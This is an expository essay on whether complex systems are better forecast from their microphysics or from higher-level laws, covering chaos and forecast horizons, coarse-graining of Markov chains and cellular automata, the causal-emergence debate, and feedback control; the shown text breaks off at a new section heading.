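# Predicting a complex system from its physics and from its higher-level laws

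## What does it mean for a system to be predictable?

A friend has promised to drive a traveller to the airport. In principle, someone could predict whether the friend will turn up by computing how every particle in the friend's body and surroundings will move, but in practice nobody comes close to doing this. The traveller instead reasons that her friend knows when the flight leaves and wants her to catch it, so she predicts that her friend will come, and she is almost certainly right.

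A forecast from a system's physics and a forecast from its higher-level laws concern the same physical object and differ only in how they describe it. Physicists, meteorologists and philosophers of mind have studied why the description that needs less computation so often gives the better forecast. The question has recently entered arguments about whether people can predict AI systems that reason better than they do.

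The *microstate* of a system is the detailed condition of every part of it at one moment. For the air in a room, this is the position and velocity of each molecule. A *macrostate* is a summary that many microstates share, such as the air's pressure or "the car is at the door". A *law* is a regularity in how a description of the system changes over time or in how some of its quantities relate to others. Newton's equations describe how microstates change over time. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates pressure, volume, amount of gas and temperature without describing individual molecules. *Prediction* (Sornette and Osorio, 2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet the gas law describes the air well.

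*Physical-level prediction* means forecasting a system by computing how its smallest relevant parts move under physical law. A *higher-level law* is a regularity stated in another discipline's terms, such as temperature, price, belief or goal.

### Predictable in what respect, and for whom

Whether a system is predictable depends on which quantity is being forecast and how far ahead. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's temperature in Paris, but not where a given raindrop will land. The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a forecaster can predict a quantity before the error exceeds a stated tolerance. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines it using a measure of forecast quality and a threshold below which a forecast stops being useful. The horizon is the time at which average quality falls below that threshold.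 It therefore depends partly on what the user needs, and a user who tolerates more error gets a longer horizon from the same model.

A forecast can be useful without giving a number. *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems* (Polhill, Hare et al., 2021) calls a forecast useless if it makes every outcome equally likely, but one that only rules out some outcomes may help someone who cares about those outcomes.

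Whether a system is predictable also depends on what the predictor knows and how much it can compute. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with three games. In tic-tac-toe, extra thinking doesn't help because most people already play perfectly. In chess it helps a great deal, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no amount of thinking can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces, because the player never knew its position exactly enough.

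A complete claim of predictability therefore specifies what information and computing power the predictor has, what quantity it can forecast, how accurately, and how far ahead. Ecologists make a related distinction between *intrinsic* predictability, which the best possible model of a system would achieve, and *realised* predictability, which an actual model achieves. Petchey and colleagues note that a fully deterministic system has perfect intrinsic predictability, since exact knowledge would give exact forecasts. In practice, forecasts of real systems are limited, and they cite a laboratory community of aquatic species whose numbers were predictable for only 15 to 30 days.

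### Laplace's predictor and the obstacles to it

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic picture of a predictor without limits in his 1814 *Essay on probabilities*. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and that could analyse all of it. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. He took astronomy as his model, where Alexis Clairaut had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and so forecast its return in 1759. Laplace held that a molecule of air moves as lawfully as a planet, and that the two seem different only because we know less about the molecule.

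*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) splits this predictor's ability into three powers: observing the exact starting state, knowing the true laws, and computing their consequences arbitrarily fast. Real predictors fall short on each, for largely unrelated reasons.

No one can measure a complex system completely and exactly, because there is too much to measure and no instrument is perfect. Heninger and Johnson (2023) add in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some error at the atomic scale, no matter how intelligent the observer is.

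Computation can fail even when the starting state is known exactly. Some processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method finds their exact future faster than running them step by step. Polhill and colleagues insist that "intractable" is the right word for complex systems, because the calculation exists but would take far too long.

If the laws are probabilistic, as on standard readings of quantum mechanics, Laplace's predictor can no longer be certain what will happen. Frigg and colleagues point out that it would still make perfect probability forecasts.

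### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Chaos is what turns a small failure of measurement into a large failure of prediction. In a chaotic system, two starting states that differ by a tiny amount δ₀ move apart exponentially, so that after time t the gap is about δ₀e^(λt). The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Setting the gap equal to the largest error the user will tolerate, and solving for t, gives the horizon:

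horizon = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerance. A thousandfold growth takes about ten doublings, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. Instruments a million times more accurate would add about twenty doublings, which is only about 40 more days. Halving λ would double the horizon. A forecaster may therefore gain more by switching to a quantity whose errors grow more slowly than by buying better instruments.

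The formula is only a guide. *Predictability*, a review of the physics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, derives it and then calls it "too naive" for realistic systems. One problem is that λ is an average, while the growth of errors varies with the starting point. For a standard three-equation model of chaos, the review reports an average horizon of 10.8 time units at one setting, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. At another setting the average was 8.2 and the standard deviation about 4.4, so the average was much less useful for forecasting.

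Their other, deeper objection is that a horizon belongs to a particular quantity rather than to a whole system. Two planets and a small asteroid on a chaotic path form one system with one largest λ, and a careless use of the formula would give the planets the same short horizon as the asteroid. In fact, the planets stay predictable for very long periods. The error in the asteroid's position grows exponentially only until the asteroid could be anywhere in its region. After that, its pull acts on the planets like faint random noise, and uncertainty about the planets grows slowly, roughly with the square root of time in the simplified model that Boffetta and colleagues analysed.

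For the atmosphere, the formula may overestimate the prediction horizon. Air moves on many scales at once, and errors grow fastest in the smallest motions before spreading to the larger ones. Each improvement in measurement confines the remaining error to smaller scales, where it grows faster, so each improvement extends the horizon by less and the horizon approaches a limit. Meteorologists have long put that limit at about two weeks. The figure goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled in five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

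Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, have challenged it. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, compared each forecast with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. Average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a subset of 61 cases tuned over 32 days, forecasts of a standard pressure-related measure stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill until day 27.5. The method needs the future weather as an input, so it shows that good starting states exist but not whether anyone could find them in time. Some of the gain also comes from cancelling GraphCast's own faults, because the same starting states reduced error by at most 21% in a different model.

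A predictor can still give sensible probabilities for a chaotic system, at least if she knows the true law. Frigg and colleagues illustrate this with a pond of fish whose numbers follow a simple chaotic rule. A "Senior Apprentice" has the right rule but only imprecise observations, so she starts with 1,024 possible states and moves them all forward. The states spread out, but they still give sensible probabilities. A "Freshman" uses a slightly wrong rule, off by at most 0.005 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. His probabilities roughly match hers after two weeks and after four, but by week eight the two distributions hardly overlap, and he is confident of things that do not happen. Critics deny that this example threatens real weather forecasts, and one example is weak support for a general claim. It does show that using an almost correct law can be worse than admitting ignorance.

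### Next month's weather and next January's cold

According to Heninger and Johnson, detailed simulations of the weather more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than predictions based on past records for the same place and time of year. People can predict years ahead that January in Chicago will be colder than July, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a given afternoon next month.

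The seasonal forecast succeeds because it predicts an average over many days, in which individual storms largely cancel out. That average depends mainly on how much sunlight the northern hemisphere receives, and very little on today's winds. The sunlight depends on the Earth's tilt and orbit, which astronomers can compute far ahead. Lecture slides from Colorado State University describe weather, in the usual technical terms, as an initial-value problem, in which the outcome depends on the present state, and climate as a boundary-value problem, in which the outcome depends on the conditions imposed on the system.

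Discussing a possible doubling of carbon dioxide, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who did much to found the study of chaos, wrote that people would really want a forecast of how the next century's climate will differ from the present one (Lorenz, 1975). If they lacked the skill to make one, they might have to settle for knowing how long-run statistics depend on the concentration of carbon dioxide.

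Chaos still makes the forecast for that afternoon in Chicago poor, even though the seasons are predictable. When individual events are unpredictable, their statistics aren't always stable either. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose long-run averages drift unpredictably, and others that settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how they start. Whether a system has a reliable average therefore has to be checked case by case.

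### Three meanings of "complex"

People often cite complexity as the reason a system is unpredictable. Boffetta and colleagues remark that so many fields have used the word that its meaning has sometimes become vague. People use it for at least three different ideas.

The air in an office is complex in the sense that it has many parts, but its pressure is easy to predict. Even a system with a single variable can be chaotic. For example, if you start with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly double it and drop anything before the decimal point, any error in the starting number doubles at every step.

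On one definition, a system is complex if no short recipe reproduces its behaviour. Boffetta and colleagues imagine sending the record of a chaotic process to a friend on Mars. The sender can transmit the rule once, but must send a fresh starting value each time the friend's copy drifts past the tolerance, which takes λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time. A periodic motion takes almost no data to send, because one cycle is enough. On this definition, "complex systems are unpredictable" is close to a tautology, because λ measures both complexity and unpredictability.

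*Behaviour that is laborious to compute.* A very short rule can have consequences that take a lot of computation to work out. The standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 according to their neighbours. The simplest family has only 256 rules, each of which can be written in eight binary digits. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who classified them, nevertheless claimed that the only way to learn what the most intricate ones will do is to run them.

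Adding parts to a system may increase the computation needed to work out its behavior, the length of its description, both, or neither. So the fact that a system has more parts is not enough to show that it is harder to predict.

### The thesis in two forms

The central claim is that, for some systems and some quantities, a forecast from a higher-level law is more accurate at a given horizon than a physical-level prediction. The *modest form* of the claim applies to limited predictors, which have imperfect measurements and finite computers. The *strong form* extends it to Laplace's predictor.

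The strong form is false as a claim about accuracy. A macrostate is a summary of a microstate, so a predictor that knows the future microstate can work out the macrostate from it. If the laws involve chance, the predictor can find the probability that the car arrives by adding up the probabilities of all the microstates in which it does. The higher-level law can be as accurate as this predictor but never more accurate. A defender of the strong form must therefore mean something else, perhaps that the ideal predictor would miss a pattern or would explain less.

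The modest form, by contrast, risks being too obvious, since any method beats a calculation that nobody can carry out. It becomes interesting when forecasters can include more physical detail but doing so makes their forecasts worse. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI weather models, gives an example from a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Neural networks that trained on all the variables at the finest time step forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks that trained on only the slow variables at coarser steps. The researchers suggest that the coarse networks learn the average influence of the fast variables without inheriting their rapid error growth.

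The same team found a similar pattern in four published versions of Pangu-Weather, a leading AI forecasting model. The version that advances a day at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and the hourly version for 2.0 days. The hourly version must feed its own output back in twenty-four times as often, which could account for part of that drop, so the toy atmosphere is the cleaner evidence. The toy atmosphere also shows where the modest form stops applying. The researchers generated its "true" history by solving its equations, so a predictor with those equations and the exact starting values would reproduce that history and outperform every network.

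The evidence is weaker for people. AI Impacts argues that where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second, while ordinary rules of thumb about people stay partly reliable for much longer. It bases this on the analogy with weather, where records outperform long simulations. Nobody has run the comparison on a brain, and AI Impacts concedes that the parts of the brain behind some behavior may not be chaotic.

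## Why can ignoring detail make prediction easier?

*Coarse-graining* means replacing microstates with macrostates according to a fixed rule, as when a physicist replaces the velocities of all the molecules in a room with one temperature. This always discards information, but it can still make prediction easier, because a summary of many parts may fluctuate far less than the parts do and may follow a law that needs no other information as input.

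### Averages of many parts

Suppose someone flips a fair coin 100 times. Recording the full sequence takes 100 binary digits, while recording the number of heads takes seven. The expected number of heads is 50, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5, or 10% of the expected number. For a million flips, the sequence takes a million digits and the count takes only 20. The expected number of heads is 500,000, and the standard deviation is 500, or 0.1% of the expected number.

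The general rule comes from adding up N independent parts, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The means add, so the expected total is Nμ. When the parts are independent, the squares of their standard deviations also add, so the total has a standard deviation of σ√N. Dividing one by the other gives

relative fluctuation = (σ/μ) × 1/√N

For a fair coin that counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, μ and σ are both ½, so the relative fluctuation is exactly 1/√N. The average of many such independent parts settles on μ as N grows, which is the *law of large numbers*, and the formula gives the rate at which this happens.

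Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, writes the temperature of a gas as an average over its molecules' squared speeds, with a relative uncertainty of 1/√N for N molecules. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so the uncertainty is about six parts in a trillion, which no thermometer could detect. For ten molecules it is about a third, and Rizi notes that temperature loses its descriptive power in such small systems.

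The result depends on the parts being independent. If every pair of parts has a correlation of ρ, the average has a variance of (σ²/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which approaches ρσ² rather than zero as N grows. With a correlation of only 0.01, the average of a million coins fluctuates about as much as the average of 100 independent ones.

Correlations between nearby parts do less harm. Gluing the million coins into stacks of 100, so that each stack lands as one, raises the relative fluctuation from 0.1% to 1%, but the fluctuation still falls as 1/√N as more stacks are added. Parts can also offset one another, which makes the average steadier than if they were independent. The rule also fails if one part can dominate the total, as one billionaire would dominate the average wealth of a village.

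Rizi describes a fridge magnet that loses its magnetism when heated past a critical temperature of around 450°C. At that temperature, the electrons' spins are correlated over unlimited distances, so a sample no longer contains many independent regions to average over. Physicists can still predict a good deal there, because materials with very different microscopic structures follow the same large-scale laws near their critical points.

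### When a summary has its own law

Even if an average is steady today, it may not be enough to forecast tomorrow's average. Two rooms with the same average temperature will cool at different rates if one has its warmest air next to the window, because the average leaves out where the warm air is.

For a macrostate to have a self-contained law, two procedures must give the same answer. One forecaster summarises the system and then applies the macro law to the summary. The other applies the micro law to the full system and then summarises the result. If C is the coarse-graining, f the micro law and g the macro law, the condition is

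C(f(x)) = g(C(x)) for every microstate x

Mathematicians say that summarising and evolving *commute*. The condition also makes sense for systems that involve chance, where f and g give probabilities. Take a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state:

| From | to a | to b | to c | to a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
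| b | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

State a usually leads to b, and b most often leads to a, but both move to c with probability 0.3, as the last column shows. Merging a and b into a single state M therefore gives a two-state chain with exact probabilities, in which M stays at M with probability 0.7 and c moves to M with probability 0.4.

The agreement continues over later steps. Starting from a, the chance of being in a after two steps is 0.37 and the chance of being in b is 0.24. Starting from b, the chances are 0.21 and 0.40. Both pairs add up to 0.61, which the merged chain gives directly as 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4. A forecaster using the merged chain can't tell a from b, but she doesn't need to in order to predict M.

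Merging b and c instead breaks the condition, because the chance of staying in the merged group is 0.5 from b and 0.8 from c, and the merger hides which of the two the system is in. If the system starts in a and then enters the group, it has a 0.6 chance of staying for the next step. If it stays, the chance of staying again is 0.7, because it is now more likely to be in c. A forecaster who uses this summary therefore has to track how long the system has been in the group, although the original chain required no history. Rizi describes a related complication in biological, cognitive and social systems, where the coarse variables store information about the past and their laws become harder to handle.

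Few real systems meet the condition exactly. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree and uses a "defect" to measure how far a macro law departs from the coarse-grained behaviour. A small defect can build up over many steps, so an approximate macro law also has a forecast horizon.

The condition also assumes that someone can list the system's possible states beforehand. Pessoa (2024), in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, argues that biological systems keep expanding their range of possible states, so no fixed list is adequate. If he is right, biologists may be unable even to state the condition exactly for an organism.

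### Coarse-graining cellular automata

Computational irreducibility seems to rule out shortcuts that ignore detail, because no method can predict the exact future of an irreducible process faster than running it. Wolfram argued that such processes are common in nature, and that this explains why scientists struggle to model complex systems.

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld noticed that this argument applies only to predicting the exact future. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they looked for coarser questions about Wolfram's cellular automata that could be answered quickly. They worked with the 256 elementary rules. Each rule assigns an output to each of the eight possible patterns of a cell and its two neighbours, from 111 down to 000. The outputs, read in that order as a binary number, give the rule its name.

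The procedure first divides the row into blocks of N cells. It then runs the original rule for N steps on every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks to find what the middle block becomes. Up to this point, the procedure has discarded no information.

Then they choose a projection, which assigns a coarser symbol to each block pattern, such as 1 if every cell in the block is 1 and 0 otherwise. Finally they check that any two arrangements of three blocks with the same projection produce middle blocks with the same projection. If any pair fails, they reject the projection and try another. If every pair passes, they have a coarse automaton that exactly reproduces the projected history of the original for every starting row, and each of its steps covers N steps of the original.

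Rule 146 is simple enough to check by hand. It turns 111, 100 and 001 into 1 and every other three-cell pattern into 0, and its output looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with a single cell, which is 1 if the block is 111 and 0 otherwise.

To find the coarse rule, we need to know which values of five adjacent cells v, w, x, y and z can produce three adjacent 1s in one step. The triples vwx, wxy and xyz must each be 111, 100 or 001.

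- If vwx is 111, then wxy begins with 11 and can only be 111. The same reasoning makes xyz 111, so the five cells are 11111.
- If vwx is 100, then wxy begins with 00 and can only be 001. That makes xyz begin with 01, and none of the three allowed triples does.
- If vwx is 001, then wxy begins with 01, which is already impossible.

So 111 arises only from 11111. By the same argument, five adjacent 1s arise only from seven, and seven only from nine. A full block therefore requires nine adjacent 1s three steps earlier, so the block and both its neighbours must have been full. Conversely, nine adjacent 1s leave seven after one step, then five, then three. At the coarse level, a cell becomes 1 exactly when it and both its neighbours were 1. This is rule 128, one of the simplest rules in the family.

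A forecaster can predict rule 128 from the starting row without simulating it, because a cell is 1 after t coarse steps only if it and the t cells on each side of it all started as 1. For example, an isolated run of 21 full blocks shrinks by one block at each end per coarse step, so it disappears after 11 coarse steps, or 33 steps of rule 146.

Some of the detail that this summary drops has large effects. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small segment of rule 146's starting row without changing its projection. The difference spread through the fine pattern without limit, but the coarse histories were identical. This resembles the three-state chain, where a and b have different futures but the same chance of leading to M. They contrast dropping such detail with dropping details whose effects soon die out. Using blocks of six cells, they found two pairs of patterns in rule 146 that differ only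 in details of the second kind, but merging each pair reduces the number of block states only from 64 to 62.

The coarse law for rule 146 is exact, but it covers little of what the automaton does. In a random starting row, a given block is full after three steps only if nine particular cells all began as 1, a 1-in-512 chance. After six steps, the chance is 1 in 32,768. The coarse law soon predicts a row of almost all 0s, which gives no information about the intricate pattern of individual cells.

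#### Which rules they could coarse-grain

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes of behavioural complexity. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every projection onto two symbols (65,534 projections for blocks of four). They also ran a second search that merged two block patterns, then kept merging others until the consistency check succeeded.

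Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, replaces each block of two cells with a single cell whose state is the number of cars in the block. The three states, zero, one and two, correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

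The 16 rules they failed to coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of each made by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. Twelve of these produce random-looking patterns. The other four, rule 154 and its variants, belong to a class of rules with simple periodic or nested patterns, so a rule that looks simple isn't always easy to coarse-grain.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed for lack of computing power rather than for a deeper reason, but they didn't know. They argued that large-scale rules have a lot of structure. The table of outputs for a block rule grows enormously with the block size, yet a short program can always generate it, because the program needs only the original eight outputs and an instruction to run them N times. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules pass the consistency check, compared with about one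 in 16 million randomly chosen automata with four symbols. They conjectured that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale, and supported this with numerical experiments but did not prove it.

#### The trivial case of rule 110

Rule 110 matters most for Wolfram's argument, because it is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. It can carry out any computation that a computer can, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to answer them.

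Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-graining of rule 110 replaces each block of five cells with one coarse cell, which is 1 if the block is 01010 and 0 otherwise. Rule 110 can't produce 01010, so the pattern can appear only at the start. After one coarse step, every coarse cell is 0 and stays 0, which is the behaviour of rule 0. The resulting forecast is always right, but we learn from it only that one particular pattern will never appear after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe this predictability as trivial.

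Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, reports that rule 110 becomes a much simpler, predictable system after coarse-graining. He concludes from this that irreducibility doesn't hamper physics, and says he believes the same of all natural and social sciences with empirical foundations. The reduction to rule 0 is far too weak to support these broader claims.

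A better example in the longer paper is a 14-state automaton that can also carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to a four-state automaton that tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original and whose cells never change. The original design left some entries in the rule table open, and the result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in. Nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible at the time.

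The study therefore shows that an irreducible process can have an exact and simple higher-level law, but not how often such a law predicts something a forecaster would want to know.

### Can a summary carry more information than the full description?

All of these results fit the modest form of the thesis. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a macro description of a system can carry more causal information than a complete micro description, which sounds like the strong form. They called this *causal emergence*. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), the information theorist Simon DeDeo endorsed the idea for beliefs and desires, which he regards as real causes. He said a more fine-grained description "would actually miss those causes".

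*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) explains the measure behind the claim, called *effective information*. If an experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often and lets it take one step each time, effective information is the number of bits that the starting state gives about the next state. It is high when each state reliably leads to a different next state, and low when the transitions are random or many states lead to the same next state.

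Hoel's main example is a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, and if it starts in the eighth, it stays there. Its effective information is about 0.54 bits (Hoel gives 0.55). Merging the first seven states gives two macrostates, and the system always stays in the one where it starts. If the experimenter sets the system to each macrostate equally often, the effective information is 1 bit, so the coarser description appears to carry almost twice as much.

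The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calls this a normalisation issue. The two figures come from different experiments. Setting eight microstates equally often puts the system in the large macrostate seven times out of eight, while the second calculation puts it there only half the time. Using the same experiment for both descriptions removes the difference:

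| How the experimenter chooses starting states | Eight microstates | Two macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| Each microstate equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Each macrostate equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the micro figure in the first row with the macro figure in the second. Within either row, the macro description has no advantage over the micro one. Aaronson notes that it can't have an advantage for prediction, because the microstate already determines the macrostate.

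Another of Hoel's examples shows the same thing without any dispute over weights. It is a network of six logic gates that follow fixed rules with no randomness. Hoel calculates an effective information of 2.43 bits for the full network and 3 bits for a coarser version. But the full network's current state already determines its next state, so no summary could improve the forecast. The full network scores lower because many of its states lead to the same next state.

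Effective information can also fall when a merge meets the consistency condition and rise when it doesn't. In the three-state chain above, merging a and b meets the condition exactly but lowers effective information from 0.18 to 0.07 bits. For the opposite case, suppose state 1 leads to states 1 and 2 with equal probability, state 2 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and state 3 never changes. Merging states 1 and 2 raises effective information from 0.79 to 0.85 bits but violates the condition, because the chance of leaving the merged group is 0 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* describes later work that also requires macrostates to predict microstates to a set accuracy.

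#### Hoel's replies and the revised theory

Hoel has defended his choice of weights in several ways. In his 2016 paper, he suggests that nature may drive some systems in a pattern that suits the macro description. In *A primer on causal emergence*, he attributes Aaronson's criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory.

*Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) gives a more concrete reason for choosing weights separately at each scale. An engineer testing whether a switch controls a light gives "on" and "off" equal weight, regardless of how many atomic arrangements each covers. This is reasonable for questions about control, but it makes the result depend partly on what the experimenter can set. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) acknowledges that a badly chosen intervention "might reveal more about the probe itself than the system".

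Researchers have also tested whether causal emergence depends on this one measure. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) and a later journal article, *Consilience in Causation*, report it for more than a dozen measures of causation and for several ways of choosing interventions. The 2022 paper found one exception, in which overall effective information showed no gain when it was calculated from the frequencies with which states actually occur. That exception is the relevant case for a forecaster who watches a system without intervening in it.

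Hoel's 2026 paper revises the theory. One problem it lists with the first version is the reliance on equally weighted interventions. The new version discards macro descriptions that fail a consistency test, and it scores causes by how sufficient and how necessary they are for their effects. Hoel reports gains at the macro level even when the micro and macro scales use the same observed frequencies.

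Those gains don't require additional information. One version of the new score is the information in bits divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. With the same weights at both scales, the eight-state system has 0.54 bits whether it is described with eight states or two. The score still triples, from 0.54/3 = 0.18 to 0.54/1 = 0.54, because the coarser description has fewer states.

The theory may still be useful for explanation. Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of its molecules wasn't, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. He grants that someone with full knowledge of the particles could presumably predict the reading, but replies that "prediction is not the same thing as causation". He therefore abandons the strong form as a claim about accuracy,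 which leaves the question of whether macrostates are better causes.

#### Emergence and unpredictability

The debate about emergence remains unsettled, partly because scientists define the word differently. In his review *Emergence* (2025, revised July 2026), McKenzie calls a property of a whole system emergent if the individual parts lack it. Others have proposed unpredictability and irreducibility as criteria, but according to McKenzie nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for this kind of novelty. Temperature is emergent in his sense because no single molecule has one, yet the temperature of a gas is easy to forecast.

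Rizi distinguishes *weak* emergence, in which large-scale behaviour follows from the parts in principle but is hard to derive in practice, from *strong* emergence, in which higher levels obey fundamental laws of their own. He says that scientists almost always mean the weak kind, and that invoking the strong kind for minds or societies is not scientific. Philosophers who defend strong emergence would disagree. Coarse-graining can be justified without strong emergence, because in every example above the macro law follows from the micro law.

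McKenzie also points out that solids and liquids are simple enough for definitive analysis, while brains and economies aren't. So the fact that temperature and pressure follow reliable laws is weak evidence that any given summary of a person or a market will too.

### How a poor summary creates randomness

A bad choice of macrostates can make a perfectly predictable system look random. For example, suppose a clock cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. Someone who groups 1 and 2 as A, and 3 and 4 as B, can't tell from A alone what comes next, because the clock stays in A from state 1 but moves to B from state 2. Without further information, the chance of each is a half.

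Grouping the odd states together and the even states together also gives two macrostates, but these alternate with certainty, so this grouping, unlike A and B, has an exact law of its own. A forecaster using A and B can recover certainty by also remembering the previous step, since the sequence always repeats A, A, B, B.

Remembering earlier results doesn't always help predict the next one. The chaotic rule that keeps doubling a number and dropping its whole part is again an example. Suppose an observer records only whether the number is below one half at each step. In binary, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, and each observation reveals only the first digit after the point. If the starting number is random, its digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so even a complete record of earlier results doesn't help predict the next one. The results are as unpredictable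 as fair coin flips, even though the rule involves no chance.

DeDeo (2016), in *Major Transitions in Political Order*, shows a milder version in a cellular automaton. He ran a deterministic rule for a hundred steps, then reduced the detail threefold in space, and ninefold in space and time together. Large features survived, including a change to diagonal stripes about halfway through, but the coarse cells followed only probabilistic rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld would have rejected this summary because they accepted only exact laws, whereas DeDeo accepts some loss of accuracy for simplicity, provided the simplified system still behaves fairly reliably.

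The details a forecaster can safely drop depend on how parts of the system affect each other. Averaging neighbouring points often works in physics because distant points affect each other only through the points between them. DeDeo warns that in a living cell, averaging a fragment of RNA with the molecules next to it could destroy the information that matters. He suggests counting the copies of each RNA sequence across the whole cell, however far apart they are.

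## When do extra parts make behaviour more predictable, and when less?

Coarse-graining makes a system easier to forecast by changing its description. Changing the system itself, often by adding parts, can also make it easier to forecast. Each new part adds to the computation needed for a physical-level prediction, but some parts counteract disturbances that would otherwise make forecasts of a particular quantity less accurate.

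### A heated room

Suppose a heater running at constant output keeps a room at 20 °C in ordinary weather. A cold spell then cools the room until it settles at 10 °C. Forecasting this room's temperature therefore requires forecasting the weather too.

The owner now adds a thermometer and a controller that turns the heater up in proportion to how far the room has fallen below 20 °C. The strength of this response is the *gain*. With a gain of 9, each degree of shortfall brings enough extra heat to warm the room by 9 °C. If the room settles e degrees below 20 °C, then e equals the 10 °C of cooling minus the extra heating:

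e = 10 − 9e, so e = 10/(1 + 9) = 1 °C

The cold spell that used to cool the room by 10 °C now cools it by 1 °C. In general, feedback with a gain of K divides the effect of a steady disturbance by 1 + K, as Bechhoefer (2005) explains in *Feedback for physicists*. In his simplest model, the effects of temporary disturbances also die away 1 + K times as fast. If the unregulated room took five hours to recover from an open window, the regulated one would take half an hour.

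A forecaster therefore needs to know little about the room's starting temperature, because small errors in it shrink instead of growing exponentially as they would in a chaotic system. Ellis (2005) writes in *Physics and the Real World* that under feedback control "the outcome is determined by the goals rather than the initial data". This is only approximately true for the room with a gain of 9, because a tenth of the disturbance remains. A controller that keeps adding heat for as long as any shortfall lasts removes that remaining tenth. Bechhoefer notes that such a room reaches its target whatever the controller's exact strength, though too strong a response can make the temperature oscillate instead.

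Regulating a room's temperature shifts the effect of unpredictable weather from the temperature to fuel use. In the unregulated room, the heater burned the same amount of fuel every day and the temperature varied. In the regulated room, the temperature barely varies, but fuel use rises and falls with the weather, which makes the gas bill harder to forecast.

The thermometer also becomes a new source of error. If it reads 1 °C too high, the room settles 0.9 °C too cold, because feedback passes on a fraction K/(1 + K) of any steady sensor error. This fraction and the fraction of the disturbance that remains, 1/(1 + K), add up to 1, so raising the gain reduces the effect of the disturbance but increases the effect of the sensor error.

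The heater's maximum output sets a further limit. If it can supply only 6 °C of extra warmth, the 10 °C cold spell leaves the room 4 °C short, and each further degree of cooling outside lowers the room temperature by a full degree. Zywno's textbook *Introduction to Control Systems* lists this kind of saturation among the risks of high gain, along with oscillation and wear on the equipment.

Telephone engineers in the 1920s and 1930s used feedback to deal with unreliable parts. Bechhoefer describes how their amplifiers drifted over time, which made calls too loud or too soft. The engineers built amplifiers with far more gain than they needed and fed part of the output back to oppose the input. If the raw amplifier multiplies a signal by A and a fraction β of the output returns, the whole circuit multiplies it by A/(1 + Aβ). With β = 0.1, the circuit's gain is 9.99 when A is 10,000 and 9.98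 when A halves to 5,000. Åström's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) lists making "good systems from bad components" among the benefits of feedback.

### Three copies of a bit

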